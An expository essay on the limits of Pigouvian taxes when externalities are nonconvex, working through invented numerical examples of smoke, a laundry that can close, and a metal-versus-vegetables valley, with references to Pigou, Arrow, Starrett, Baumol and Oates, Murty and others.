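# Nonconvex externalities and the limits of pricing harm at its marginal damage

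## How a tax equal to marginal damage works and what it assumes

An externality is a cost or benefit that an action puts on other people and that the price of the action leaves out. In the textbook case of factory smoke, the owner pays for coal and labour but not for the extra soap and fuel that households downwind have to buy. In 1918 the Manchester Air Pollution Advisory Board tried to estimate this cost by comparing weekly washing costs in smoky Manchester with those in clean Harrogate. The difference came to 7½ pence per household per week, or more than £290,000 a year for the whole city. The Cambridge economist Arthur Cecil Pigou used the survey in the book that most economists treat as the source of the theory, as *Pigou in the 21st Century* (Edenhofer, Franks and Kalkuhl, 2021) recounts.

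In *The Economics of Welfare*, first published in 1920, Pigou distinguished an investment's return to the person who makes it from its return to society. Self-interest evens out private returns across industries but not social returns, so where the two differ, the market puts too much into harmful activities and too little into helpful ones. Pigou proposed taxes and subsidies as the remedy. In a passage that Edenhofer and colleagues quote, he wrote that for an industry whose private return exceeds its social return, several tax rates would raise welfare and there would be "one rate of tax, which would have the optimum effect".

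A Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Pigou, is a charge per unit of a harmful activity, equal to marginal damage at the intended outcome. Marginal damage is the extra harm done by one more small unit of the activity. The tax's link to Pigou is less direct than the name suggests. Medema (2020), in *“Exceptional and Unimportant”?*, finds that economists paid almost no attention to externalities for three decades after Pigou's book. Banzhaf (2020), in *A History of Pricing Pollution*, adds that the specialists who proposed charges on river pollution in the 1960s hardly mentioned him, and that the label "Pigouvian" spread only in the 1970s. Ronald Coase attacked the approach in 1960, and William Baumol defended it in 1972. Murty (2006), in *Externalities and Fundamental Nonconvexities*, credits the modern version of the tax to Pigou and Baumol together.

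### The well-behaved case

Suppose a factory emits *e* units of smoke a year. The numbers in this and all later worked examples are invented. The factory's marginal benefit, meaning what one more unit of smoke is worth to it, is 100 − *e*. This is also the cost of avoiding that unit by fitting a filter or cutting output. The first unit is worth nearly 100, the fiftieth about 50, and the hundredth nothing, so without a tax the factory emits 100 units. Marginal damage to the neighbours is *e*, so the first unit does almost no harm and the hundredth does about 100.

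On a graph of money per unit against units of smoke, marginal benefit is a straight line that falls from 100 to zero at 100 units, and marginal damage is a straight line that rises from the origin. They cross at 50 units and a height of 50. The area under each line, up to any level of smoke, is the total benefit or total damage at that level. The triangle between the lines to the left of the crossing is a net gain of 2,500, and the triangle to the right is a net loss of the same size. An untaxed factory emits until its marginal benefit is zero, at 100 units. Total benefit and total damage are then both 5,000, so society is no better off than with no factory.

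Total benefit is 100*e* − *e*²/2 and total damage is *e*²/2, so net benefit is 100*e* − *e*², which peaks at *e* = 50. The first-order condition for this peak is that marginal benefit equals marginal damage. If they differed, a small change in *e* in one direction would raise net benefit. The second-order condition shows whether a point that meets the first is a local maximum or a local minimum. For a maximum, marginal damage must cross marginal benefit from below on the graph, so that units just before the crossing add to net benefit and units just after it reduce it.

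Both tests cover only outcomes near a given point. Convexity ensures that a local best is also the best outcome overall. Damage is convex if each further unit does at least as much harm as the one before, and benefits are concave if each further unit is worth no more than the one before. A set of production possibilities is convex if any blend of two feasible plans is also feasible. When benefits are concave and damage is convex, and at least one of them strictly so, the marginal benefit and marginal damage lines can cross only once, so a regulator who finds a crossing has found the best outcome. A nonconvexity is a shape of costs, damages or production possibilities for which an outcome can pass the local tests and still not be the best.

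With a tax of *t* on each unit of smoke, the factory keeps 100*e* − *e*²/2 − *te*, which is highest when it emits 100 − *t*. At a tax of 50 it emits 50, without being told how much to emit or knowing what smoke does to washing. It pays 2,500 in tax and keeps 1,250, while the neighbours suffer damage of 1,250. The tax bill is twice the damage because the factory pays a rate equal to the fiftieth unit's harm on every unit, including the early ones that did very little harm. This gap causes no problem here, but it will matter shortly.

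The definition uses damage at the *intended* outcome because a tax set at current damage can be too high. Baumol and Oates (1971), in *The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment*, imagine a factory whose output now does 50 cents of damage per unit but would do 20 cents after the best possible adjustment. The right tax is 20 cents, and a tax of 50 cents would cut the activity too far. The same mistake is worse in the smoke example, where the untaxed factory does marginal damage of 100. A tax of 100 closes the factory and leaves net benefit at zero, the same as with no tax.

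The same point applies to the social cost of carbon, the best-known real estimate of marginal damage. Edenhofer and colleagues define it as the discounted marginal damage from extra emissions along a given emissions path, and they list model estimates from $7 to more than $100 a ton. Some of that spread comes from climate science and some from value judgements such as the discount rate. But even a perfect estimate would apply only to the path used to calculate it, and the tax has to equal marginal damage on the path it is meant to bring about.

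A regulator who cannot draw the curves might still find the right tax by trial and error. Suppose she starts with a tax of 30, the factory emits 70 units, and she measures marginal damage of 70, so the tax is too low. If she moves the tax a quarter of the way towards measured damage each time, it goes to 40, then 45, then 47.5, approaching 50. If she instead resets it to the full measured damage, it goes to 70, the factory cuts emissions to 30, marginal damage falls to 30, the tax returns to 30, and the cycle repeats for ever. Where marginal damage rises more steeply than marginal benefit falls, full resets make the tax swing wider each time. With smooth, well-behaved curves, small enough steps always converge. Baumol and Oates warned that convergence was not guaranteed even in theory, and they doubted that any government would keep revising a tax based on such difficult measurements.

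### Supporting the optimum, supporting only the optimum, and finding it

The tax of 50 has three separate properties here. First, it supports the optimum, where a price supports an outcome if people facing that price choose it. Second, the optimum is the only outcome supported by the rule "charge marginal damage", because at any other level of smoke, a tax equal to the marginal damage at that level would lead the factory to change how much it emits. Third, the regulator can find the tax by adjustment. The cycle between 30 and 70 shows that this search can fail even when the tax would support the optimum, and only the optimum, if the regulator announced it.

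Support itself fails when the trouble lies on the factory's side. Give the factory a yearly cost of 2,000 that it escapes only by closing. Damage is as well-behaved as before, and 50 units is still the best outcome, worth 2,500 − 2,000 = 500 to society. But a factory that pays 50 a unit has only 1,250 left to set against the 2,000, so it closes. No flat rate supports 50 units. A rate just under 37 keeps the factory open, but at about 63 units, where society gains roughly 325 instead of 500. (The search fails too, of course, since there is nothing for it to settle on.)

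*The Organization of Economic Activity* (Arrow, 1969) treats the general version of this problem. It separates two assumptions behind the case for prices, that a market exists for everything that affects anyone and that preferences and production possibilities are convex. If both hold, prices can bring about any efficient outcome (one where nobody can gain without somebody else losing), provided that the government can redistribute resources at the start. An externality is a missing market, and the tax supplies the missing price, but whether that price can bring about an efficient outcome depends on convexity. Arrow adds that the result stays approximately true if no indivisibility is large relative to the economy. The factory's fixed cost is therefore a serious problem when there is one factory, but a much smaller one when there are hundreds.

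With a single polluter whose benefits are concave, a tax can still support the best level of emissions when damage is nonconvex. Suppose the original factory has no fixed cost and only the harm changes. Marginal damage now rises by 4 with each unit until it reaches 100 at 25 units. It then falls by 2 with each unit, perhaps because people have shut their windows and moved their washing indoors, until it reaches 30 at 60 units, and stays there. Net benefit is highest at 20 units, where it is 1,000. Marginal damage at that point is 80, and a factory facing a tax of 80 emits 20 units. The factory weighs only its own benefits against the tax, so the shape of the neighbours' losses does not affect its choice. For the same reason, a tax equal to the factory's marginal benefit at any target between zero and 100 units will support that target, whatever the shape of the damage curve.

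When damage is nonconvex, a tax equal to marginal damage can also support emissions levels that are not optimal. At a tax of 30, the factory emits 70 units, where marginal damage is also 30. The factory has no reason to change its emissions, and net benefit is 725. At a tax of 50, it emits 50 units and marginal damage is 50, as in the well-behaved case, but net benefit is now 625 and a move in either direction would raise it. The 50-unit level satisfies the first-order condition but not the second-order condition. Only comparing total benefits minus total damage at each candidate level shows that 20 units is best.

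Adjusting the tax to match measured damage does not help, because the process starts from the factory's current level of smoke. A regulator who begins with no tax sees 100 units of smoke, measures marginal damage of 30 and sets a tax of 30. The factory cuts back to 70 units. She measures again, gets 30 again, and stops. Every measurement near that point confirms the tax, but society is 275 worse off than it could have been.

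Murty states that, in general, a Pigouvian tax can bring about any efficient outcome, but an outcome that satisfies the tax rule need not be efficient. Pigou's sentence about "one rate of tax" still holds in a sense, because the example has one best rate, 80, although the equality of tax and marginal damage is no longer enough to identify it. For a single polluter with concave benefits, the usual difficulty is therefore knowing which outcome the tax should support.

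A market in rights to make smoke would be more fragile than the tax because victims would also choose quantities. David Starrett showed in 1972 that such a market may have no equilibrium when damage levels off. Under the tax, victims don't choose how much smoke to accept at the going price, so an equilibrium can exist despite their nonconvexity, but it can also be inefficient.

### What to check before relying on the tax

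Some of the assumptions have nothing to do with the shape of the curves. One is that the tax falls on the harm itself. Plott, in *Externalities and Corrective Taxes*, points out that economists, including Pigou, had tended to tax the factory's product, when the tax belongs on the smoke except under rather restrictive conditions. The rest of the economy also has to be reasonably free of other distortions. Edenhofer and colleagues describe a large literature on how far the best rate departs from marginal damage when it is not, and they prefer to reserve the term "Pigouvian" for whichever rate maximises welfare. Finally, someone has to measure the damage, which Baumol and Oates thought was the basic difficulty, more so than the theorists' technical objections. They may well be right for many pollutants, but better measurement would not have helped the regulator who stopped at 70 units, whose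 figures were all correct.

The remaining assumptions are about shape and size, and a regulator can take them one at a time:

- **Does damage to the victim level off?** If people have already moved away or given up the activity that the harm spoils, further units cost them little, and low marginal damage may be a sign of how much they have already lost.
- **Is there more than one candidate optimum?** If marginal benefit and marginal damage could cross again somewhere far from present levels, the regulator needs a total comparison of the crossings.
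- **Is there a threshold?** At a level of the activity where harm jumps or rises very steeply, marginal damage just below the jump gives little warning of it.
- **Is each action small?** A per-unit charge assumes that no single decision changes marginal damage much. One large dam may break that assumption, and so may one very large AI training run.

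## Checking whether damage to the victim levels off

Once smoke has forced a laundry to close, more smoke can do it no further damage. Starrett (1972), in *Fundamental nonconvexities in the theory of externalities*, showed that this can make a market in pollution rights fail. Arrow had proposed such a market, on the reasoning that if an externality is a missing market, the direct remedy is to create it. Berta (2017), in *On the definition of externality as a missing market*, credits him with first working this out within the general theory of competitive markets.

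In Arrow's scheme, a polluter must buy a right from every victim for each unit of harm, at a separate price for each victim. By Murty's count, 10 polluting firms, 3 goods and 1,000 victims would need 30,000 such markets. With so few traders in each, it is hard to believe that everyone would take the price as given. In Starrett's argument, the market fails even if everyone does.

### The laundry that can always close

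Suppose a laundry earns 100 a year in clean air and loses 2 for each unit of smoke, so that it earns 100 − 2*s* at *s* units. At 50 units it earns nothing and closes, and further smoke leaves its earnings at zero. Arrow remarked, while discussing monopoly, that a firm can always make zero profits by not existing.

The laundry's production set is not convex because the laundry can close. It can earn 100 with no smoke, or close and earn zero with 100 units of smoke. An equal blend of these two feasible plans would have it earn 50 with 50 units of smoke, which is not feasible because it earns nothing at 50 units.

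The result does not depend on straight lines, and Murty proves a general version. If the production set were convex, the firm's maximum profit, plotted against smoke, would be a concave curve. Once a concave curve starts to fall, it keeps falling at least as fast, so with enough smoke the firm's profit would drop below any fixed level. But a firm that can close can stop its profit from falling below a certain level, so the set can't be convex. The proof therefore assumes that smoke does the firm some harm, that the firm has an option, such as closing, whose profit smoke can't reduce, and that smoke has no upper limit. Most of the replies to Starrett dispute the last assumption.

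### Why no price clears the market

A foundry next door to the laundry gains 3 from its first unit of smoke, and the gain falls by 0.05 with each further unit, reaching zero at 60. Without a tax or a market, the foundry emits 60 units and the laundry closes. The best outcome is 20 units, where the foundry's marginal benefit has fallen to 2, the same as the laundry's marginal damage. The foundry then gains 50 from its smoke and the laundry earns 60, for a total of 110, compared with 90 at 60 units.

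Now let the laundry sell rights to emit smoke. Its income is the price times the number of rights it sells, plus whatever it still earns from washing. If the laundry had to stay open and lose 2 on every unit of smoke, however much there was, a price of 2 would clear the market, because the foundry would buy 20 rights and the laundry would be indifferent about how many it sold. But the laundry can close, and once it has closed, more smoke does it no further harm. At a price of 2, it would therefore do better to close and sell as many rights as it could.

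| Price per right | Laundry's income if it sells 0 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 2,000 | Rights the foundry buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 4,000 | 20 |
| 1 | 100 | 80 | 50 | 100 | 2,000 | 40 |
| 0.10 | 100 | 62 | 5 | 10 | 200 | 58 |

At any positive price, the laundry does best to close and offer as many rights as it can. A lower price only raises the number of rights it must sell before closing pays. At a price of zero, it offers none because each right would cost it 2, while the foundry wants 60 rights. At a negative price, the laundry would be paying the foundry to pollute, and the gap between supply and demand would be even wider. Supply is therefore either unlimited or zero, and demand is always somewhere in between.

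Giving the rights to polluters does not produce an equilibrium either. Mallory (1988), in *La pollution est non convexe*, recounts this half of Starrett's argument. If victims have to pay polluters to hold back, other firms will demand payment too, and any that don't get it can enter the industry, pollute and collect.

### What the argument means for a tax

A Pigouvian tax can still support the best outcome. With a tax of 2, the foundry emits 20 units, pays 40 and keeps 10, while the laundry stays open and earns 60. The laundry has no pollution rights to sell, so it can't profit by closing and letting the foundry emit more. According to Murty, tax equilibria can exist despite the victim's nonconvexity as long as the victim's production set is convex in the things it chooses itself, with the level of smoke held fixed.

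The nonconvexity still matters to a regulator who has to work out the tax. Suppose the foundry is already emitting 60 units of smoke and the laundry has closed. One more unit would hurt nobody, so measured marginal damage is zero, and a tax equal to marginal damage would also be zero. The foundry's marginal benefit is zero too, so the first-order condition holds. The second-order condition also holds, since a small change in either direction lowers net benefit. But net benefit is 20 lower than it would be at 20 units of smoke.

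She can't assume that the laundry ought to reopen, either. If it is next to the factory from the first worked example, whose marginal benefit is 100 − *e*, the best outcome is 100 units of smoke and no laundry, because the factory gains far more from the smoke than the laundry's maximum loss of 100 a year. A tax of zero is then correct. Mallory draws the same contrast using a slaughterhouse upstream of a brewery. Closing the brewery is efficient if controlling the slaughterhouse's waste costs more than the brewery's whole profit, and inefficient if it costs less. In both cases the brewery closes and marginal damage is zero.

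### Limiting the number of rights

It is odd that the laundry can sell 2,000 rights when the foundry could never use more than 60. Boyd and Conley (1997), in *Fundamental nonconvexities in Arrovian markets and a Coasian solution*, accept that Arrow's markets fail, but they attribute the failure to the way Starrett and Arrow set the markets up, not to externalities as such. In Murty's summary of their case, the capacity of land, water and air to absorb waste is a limited resource that different people value for different uses. People who own shares of that capacity can trade them, but they can't sell more than exists, just as a worker can't sell more than 24 hours a day.

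With this change, Boyd and Conley recover the two standard results, that a market equilibrium is efficient and that markets can reach any efficient outcome. Smith and Conley (2004), in *Existence and Efficiency of a Price-Taking Equilibrium in an Economy*, extend the model to firms harmed by externalities, such as Starrett's laundry, and prove that an equilibrium exists.

In the laundry example, suppose the laundry may sell at most 50 rights. At a price of 2, its income is then 100 however many it sells, the foundry buys 20, and the market settles on the best outcome, so the reply succeeds. But suppose the limit is 60, the amount the foundry emits when smoke is free. Below a price of about 1.67, the laundry keeps all its rights and stays open. Above that price, it sells all 60 and closes. At exactly that price, it is willing to sell none or all 60 but nothing in between, while the foundry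 wants about 27, so the market again has no equilibrium.

A limit of 60 fails because it includes the range where damage to the laundry has levelled off. Within a limit of 50, the laundry's losses rise steadily throughout and its production set is convex. Murty notes that Boyd and Conley's result is for convex economies, and a limit gives the laundry a convex set only if it stops short of the point where the laundry closes. Natural limits don't reliably fall below that point, since a river can usually hold much more waste than its fish can survive.

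To choose a good limit on smoke, a regulator must already know whether the best outcome lies before or after the laundry closes. Next to the large factory, a limit of 50 units produces an equilibrium in which the factory buys all 50 rights and the laundry closes. Net benefit is then 3,750, compared with 5,000 at 100 units of smoke.

#### Limits that the law supplies

In practice, the law might set the limit. Mallory cites Robert Cooter's 1980 article *How the Law Circumvents Starrett's Nonconvexity* for the point that the common law implicitly does so, because nobody can sell more rights than there was pollution beforehand. Mallory adds that civil law may not do the same, and that freezing pollution at its existing level could keep new firms out of a region, particularly those whose new technologies bring new pollutants. He also says that an upper limit guarantees an equilibrium if the other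 usual assumptions hold. In the foundry's case, though, pollution beforehand was 60 units, and a limit of 60 left the market without a clearing price.

The law can avoid the difficulty more directly, because people settling a dispute need not trade at a price per unit. If the foundry may pollute freely, cutting smoke from 60 units to 20 costs it 40 and is worth 60 to the laundry, so any lump sum between 40 and 60 makes both better off. At a price of 2 for each unit cut, the laundry would owe 80 and would refuse. Alternatively, a court could make the foundry pay for the laundry's actual loss. The foundry would then gain 90 and owe 100 at 60 units, but gain 50 and owe 40 at 20 units, so it would choose 20. Both arrangements work because someone compares total gains with total losses. Chavas argues along these lines in *Coase Revisited* that efficient management of externalities remains consistent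 with maximising the parties' combined profit, even when production is nonconvex and transactions are costly.

The bargain is much harder to reach with more than one victim. Chipman and Tian (2012), in *Detrimental Externalities, Pollution Rights, and the “Coase Theorem”*, analyse one polluter and one victim who trade a fixed number of rights. They restrict their results to that case because a second victim creates a free-rider problem. Two laundries beside the foundry would each prefer the other to pay for cleaner air.

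#### Fixed resources and harms that people can keep producing

Papandreou goes further than Boyd and Conley in *Externality, Convexity and Institutions* (working paper, 2000; revised version in *Economics and Philosophy*, 2003). He separates the physical description of an economy from its institutional one, meaning who owns what and which markets exist. He argues that an externality is just a missing market or property right, and that harmful externalities have no special link with nonconvexity. On this view, Starrett's result comes from the particular structure of Arrow's markets, which in general would not even eliminate externalities.

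He has a good case about the theorem, since the limit of 50 showed that changing the market's rules can restore the equilibrium. His distinction is less helpful for setting a tax. As a physical matter, the laundry closes at 50 units of smoke under any system of property rights, and more smoke does it no further harm. A regulator who measures marginal damage at 60 units will therefore get zero, whatever the rules on who may sell what.

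Murty reconciles the two sides by distinguishing two kinds of shared goods. Some have a fixed supply, such as a piece of land or a body of water, and using them for waste crowds out other uses. If a valley has 100 hectares, a firm that dumps on 30 of them leaves 70 for walkers, and dumping can't exceed 100 hectares. Each hectare lost may well matter more than the one before. In this case, which is Boyd and Conley's, nonconvexity isn't fundamental. Firms can keep producing other shared goods, such as greenhouse gas emissions, and adding to the existing stock. Murty finds that Starrett's nonconvexity remains for harmful goods of this second kind, and the published version of 2010 includes the same result.

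The same pollutant can fit either of two models, depending on what the victim cares about. Boyd and Conley's model, as Murty reconstructs it, assumes that victims value only the clean resource and are indifferent to the waste itself. Arrow's and Starrett's model assumes the reverse. A laundry that needs clean air to dry clothes could fit the first model. But its losses still level off if the air keeps getting dirtier after it is already too dirty for drying, so the check is whether pollution can continue past the point where victims give up.

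### When smoke works like a fixed cost

A tax supports the best outcome only if the victim's own choices are convex for a given level of smoke, and the option to close can also break this condition. Economists long regarded separable externalities, which add the same amount to a firm's costs whatever it produces, as the easy case. If smoke is separable, it has no effect on the cost of washing one more load, so the laundry's best output, if it stays open, doesn't depend on the smoke, and the tax is simple to compute. *Competitive Equilibrium with Separable Externalities*, an old working paper that the California Institute of Technology put online in 2017, shows that this reasoning overlooks the option to close. In the long run a firm shuts down rather than accept losses, so its production set is nonconvex near zero output, and its supply may jump.

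Suppose washing *q* loads costs the laundry *q*²/4, and smoke costs it 2 a unit if it is open. At a price of 10 a load, it washes 20 loads and earns 100 before smoke, as in the original example. If there are 18 units of smoke, they cost it 36. The laundry then breaks even at a price of 6, where it washes 12 loads, and at any lower price it washes none. If the town wants 8 loads at a price of 6, no price for laundry will match supply to demand, even though the tax on the foundry is exactly right.

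The gap in supply matters less as the number of laundries grows. With 100 of them, some can close while others wash 12 loads each, so total supply can come close to any quantity the town wants. Arrow made the same point about indivisibilities. *Separability, Externalities, and Competitive Equilibrium*, a closely related paper, gives conditions under which a competitive equilibrium may exist and others under which it may not. A regulator with a handful of victims should therefore check whether they would still operate at the intended level of harm and the prices they would then face. With hundreds of small victims, she probably needn't worry about the gap in supply, though their combined damage may still level off.

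### How to tell whether damage has levelled off

To check for this, a regulator can compare marginal damage at the present level of smoke with average damage per unit so far. If each unit of smoke does at least as much harm as the one before, the latest unit must do at least as much as the average. So when marginal damage is below average damage, damage has levelled off somewhere on the way up. With 60 units of smoke and the laundry closed, marginal damage is zero and average damage is 100/60, or about 1.67. The regulator in the last section, who stopped at a tax of 30 and 70 units of smoke, would also have caught her mistake this way, because total damage there is 3,825, an average of nearly 55 a unit.

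The check can show that damage has levelled off, but it can't rule out that damage will level off as pollution rises. At 20 units the laundry's marginal and average damage are both 2, and we can't tell from those figures that it will close at 50. The check also requires an estimate of total damage that includes victims who have already left. A comparison like the one between Manchester and Harrogate measures total damage to the households that stayed, but it misses the people who moved away because of the smoke, whose absence makes marginal damage look low.

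It also helps to ask how victims could escape the damage. Firms can nearly always close, which is why Starrett's case is strongest for them. According to Murty, Starrett and Zeckhauser argued in *Treating External Diseconomies* (1974) that it is less compelling for consumers. In one of Murty's examples, pollution in a river reduces a swimmer's pleasure from swimming but doesn't affect her other spending. If swimming in clean water is worth 30 to her, Murty's formula makes it worth 7.5 after one unit of pollution, 3.3 after two and 1.9 after three. The first unit reduces that value by 22.5 and the third by only about 1.5. Her total loss can't exceed 30, because she can give up the river.

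In the other example, pollution reduces the value of everything the person consumes, so no fixed bundle of goods keeps her equally well off at every level of pollution. If she needs goods worth 100 in clean conditions, and the two constants in Murty's formula are small enough to ignore, she needs about 200 after one unit of pollution, 300 after two and 400 after three. Each unit adds about as much damage as the last, so damage never levels off. Noise that spoils a picnic is close to the first example, since people can picnic elsewhere. Air that damages the lungs of everyone in a city is closer to the second, at least for people who can't afford to leave.

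Mallory's case from Quebec shows how marginal damage can understate the harm once victims have stopped using polluted water. In the 1960s a depot for liquid toxic waste opened at Ville Mercier, near Montreal, with lagoons dug in sandy soil. The lagoons drained almost as fast as they filled, which made them convenient. An incinerator replaced them in 1972, but the waste had already reached the groundwater. In 1982 the provincial environment ministry barred many farms in six municipalities, and a big canning company, from using that groundwater. They had to find water elsewhere, which Mallory supposes cost them much more. After they switched, another barrel of waste in the groundwater would have added almost nothing to their bills, but they would still have borne the whole cost of the replacement water.

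## Checking for more than one candidate optimum

Starrett's laundry caused trouble because it could close. Harm from one industry to another can cause similar trouble for a whole economy, even when each industry taken alone is as simple as it could be. William Baumol and David Bradford showed this in a 1972 article, *Detrimental Externalities and Non-Convexity of the Production Set*. In the textbook chapter *Detrimental externalities and nonconvexities in the production set* (printed version 1988), Baumol and Oates (2012) conclude that if the harm is strong enough, society may have to choose among several outcomes, sometimes many, each better than anything close to it.

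### How harm bends the production frontier

Suppose a valley has 100 workers, who can either smelt metal or grow vegetables. Each metal worker makes one unit of metal. Each grower produces one unit of vegetables in clean air, but the smelter's fumes stunt the crop, so when the valley makes *X* units of metal, each grower produces only 1/(1 + 0.01*X*). Total vegetable output is therefore *Y* = (100 − *X*)/(1 + 0.01*X*). The valley sells metal at 1 and vegetables at 1.1 to the outside world, and is too small to affect either price.

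The production frontier shows the largest amount of vegetables the valley can grow for each amount of metal. Without fumes it would be a straight line, and 50 workers in each industry would make 50 units of each good. With fumes, the valley can grow only 33.3 units of vegetables if it makes 50 units of metal, so the frontier curves below the line.

The slope of the frontier is −2/(1 + 0.01*X*)². The first unit of metal reduces the valley's vegetable output by 2 units, because the worker who makes it would have grown one and its fumes reduce everyone else's crop by another. The hundredth unit reduces output by only half a unit, because the fumes have already halved what the last grower can produce and no other growers remain. The second derivative is 0.04/(1 + 0.01*X*)³, which is positive everywhere, so the whole frontier bends inward.

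This holds however weak the fumes are. If we replace 0.01 with any level of harm *h*, the second derivative becomes 2*h*(1 + 100*h*)/(1 + *hX*)³, which is positive for every *h* above zero. Baumol and Oates likewise argue that even a minor harm produces a nonconvexity in any economy with constant returns everywhere, meaning that doubling the workers in an industry doubles its output.

In most economies something also bends the frontier outward, so the frontier bends inward only if the harm is strong enough to outweigh that effect. Suppose metal has diminishing returns, so that output is ten times the square root of the number of metal workers. Without fumes the frontier would be *Y* = 100 − *X*²/100, which bows outward. With fumes it still bows outward if *h* is below 0.01, is a straight line if *h* is exactly 0.01, and bends inward if *h* is above 0.01. With *h* at 0.005 and the same prices,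 the best outcome is a mixture worth about 117 in total, including about 34.5 units of metal. It is the only candidate optimum, and a tax equal to marginal damage leads to it.

### Three outcomes that satisfy the tax rule

In the original valley, workers earn the value of what they make, less any per-unit tax on metal, and move to whichever industry pays more. The tax revenue stays in the valley. Marginal damage is the value of the vegetables that one more unit of metal destroys, which is 0.011(100 − *X*)/(1 + 0.01*X*)². In the table, the tax equals marginal damage at each level of metal output.

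| Metal | Vegetables | Total value | Tax per unit of metal | Metal worker's pay after tax | Grower's pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 110 | 1.10 | −0.10 | 1.10 |
| 20 | 66.7 | 93.3 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| 40 | 42.9 | 87.1 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 48.3 | 34.8 | 86.6 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 60 | 25 | 87.5 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| 80 | 11.1 | 92.2 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

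Three of these outcomes are consistent with the tax, because no worker would earn more by switching jobs. If everyone grows vegetables, the tax on metal is 1.10, and a worker who took up smelting would lose money. If everyone smelts, there is no crop to damage, so the tax is zero, and a worker who switched to growing vegetables in the fumes would earn 0.55 instead of 1. With about 48.3 units of metal, the tax is 0.258 and both kinds of worker earn 0.742.

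The mixture is the worst point on the frontier, although it looks like the textbook outcome, with both industries active and a moderate tax that exactly covers the harm. Total value is *X* + 1.1*Y*, and its slope is 1 − 2.2/(1 + 0.01*X*)². The slope is zero where 1 + 0.01*X* equals the square root of 2.2, at *X* = 48.3. Since total value curves upward everywhere, this is its minimum. The mixture satisfies the first-order condition for a maximum but not the second-order condition. Murty, citing Baumol and Bradford, warns that this can happen at a Pigouvian tax equilibrium.

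Comparing marginal with average damage, which revealed the laundry's losses, may give no warning here. Suppose the regulator measures damage at the mixture as the extra labour that growers need to keep producing their 34.8 units. Each unit of metal, from the first to the forty-eighth, adds 0.348 of a worker, which costs 0.258 at the going wage, so marginal and average damage are equal. If she instead holds the number of growers fixed and counts lost vegetables, average damage is 0.38 and marginal damage is 0.26, so the comparison does give a warning, even though the physical facts are the same.

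### Resetting the tax to observed damage

In 1971 Baumol and Oates hoped that a tax repeatedly reset to current damage would converge, though they warned that it might not. In the valley the tax does converge, but its end point depends on where it starts.

Suppose 60 workers are smelting when the regulator arrives. She measures marginal damage of 0.17 and charges it. Metal still pays 0.83 after the tax and vegetables pay 0.69, so some growers switch. With 80 workers in metal, she measures 0.07 and cuts the tax, which makes metal more attractive. Eventually everyone is smelting and the tax is zero. The tax has equalled measured damage at every step, and the valley's total value has risen from 87.5 to 92.2 and then to 100, so she would have good reason to think the policy was working. If she had arrived when 40 workers were smelting, the same procedure would have raised the tax until the smelter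 closed, and the valley would be earning 110.

When the tax equals marginal damage, the gap in pay between metal and vegetables equals the slope of total value. Workers therefore move in the direction that raises total value, and they end at the extreme on their side of 48.3, which is nearly always the one nearer to where they started. A valley stays at the mixture only if it starts exactly there. If one grower then leaves for the smelter, the extra fumes push growers' pay below 0.742 and others follow, even if the regulator keeps the tax fixed at 0.258.

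Smaller steps stopped the factory's tax from cycling between 30 and 70. They don't help here, because with small steps the valley reliably moves to the nearer extreme. Murty mentions a 1975 procedure by Tulkens and Schoumaker that reaches an efficient outcome through a series of tax adjustments, but they designed it for convex economies.

The outcome also depends on when the regulator starts. With no tax, the two industries pay the same only if 10 workers are smelting, and above that number workers drift towards metal. A valley with 30 metal workers therefore ends up with nothing but smelters if nobody intervenes, but it ends up growing vegetables if the regulator immediately sets a tax equal to the measured damage. If she waits until more than 48 workers have moved, the tax slows the drift but can't reverse it.

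To move the valley from all metal to all vegetables, the regulator would at first have to tax metal at more than its measured damage. Any fixed tax above 0.45 works, because a metal worker then keeps less than the 0.55 that a grower can earn even in the worst fumes. At a tax of 0.50, workers start to leave the smelter, the air clears, growers' pay rises and more workers follow. But measured damage is zero at the start and doesn't reach 0.50 until metal output has fallen to about 27. If workers move gradually, the regulator would also need the confidence to keep the tax while the valley's total value falls from 100 to 86.6 and then recovers, passing 100 again only when fewer than 10 workers are smelting.

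### Comparing totals

The regulator cannot tell which of these outcomes is best from measurements taken close to one of them. At any vegetable price between 0.5 and 2, all metal, all vegetables and one mixture satisfy the tax rule, but the best outcome switches from all metal to all vegetables when the price rises above 1. At a price of 0.9, all metal is worth 100 and all vegetables 90, yet a regulator who set the tax by observed damage could end up with either.

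The regulator has to compare the total value of each candidate. In the valley the arithmetic is easy, because total value bends upward everywhere and only the two extremes can be best. Estimating those values is harder. If the valley is all metal, she has to know what vegetables would earn in clean air, perhaps decades after anyone last grew them there. With vegetables worth 110 and metal 100, underestimating the vegetables by a little more than 9 per cent would lead her to choose metal. Baumol and Oates saw measuring marginal damage as the basic difficulty with the tax, and comparing totals requires more information, since she needs the whole benefit and harm of at least one distant outcome. Unlike marginal damage, though, the totals show which candidate is best.

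No tax can remove the need to check for more than one candidate optimum. In their chapter, Baumol and Oates point out that taxes influence where an economy settles within its production possibilities but can't change the shape of those possibilities, because technology determines it. They add that prices can lead an economy away from the best outcome, as the tax of 0.17 did for the valley with 60 smelters.

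Compromise is risky for the same reason. In their 1971 paper, Baumol and Oates recommended that governments set a standard for environmental quality and choose a tax to meet it, without trying to measure marginal damage. But they limited this advice to cases where welfare falls steeply as the harmful activity grows, over most of the relevant range. The valley doesn't meet that condition. Starting from all metal, a standard of 60 units would lower total value from 100 to 87.5, and any standard between all metal and 10 units would leave the valley worse off than no standard. In a footnote, Baumol and Oates suggested tightening a standard whenever the marginal benefit exceeds the marginal cost, which they thought would reach the same end point as the ideal tax, "at least if the optimal solution were unique".

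The number of candidates can grow quickly. If the choice in each of ten valleys is between metal and vegetables, there are 1,024 combinations in which every valley is at one extreme or the other, and each is better than any nearby alternative. With fixed outside prices, the regulator can settle each valley separately, using only ten comparisons. If the valleys are large enough for one valley's crop to affect prices in another, she can't treat them separately and may have to compare the combinations.

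Murty reports that Leonid Hurwicz proved a more general result in 1999. Hurwicz considered a broad class of schemes in which each party knows only its own circumstances and the parties communicate through a finite set of signals, such as prices and taxes. He showed that no such scheme can guarantee an efficient outcome in every economy with externalities, once nonconvex ones are included. Hurwicz did obtain a positive result for externalities weak enough to keep the economy convex.

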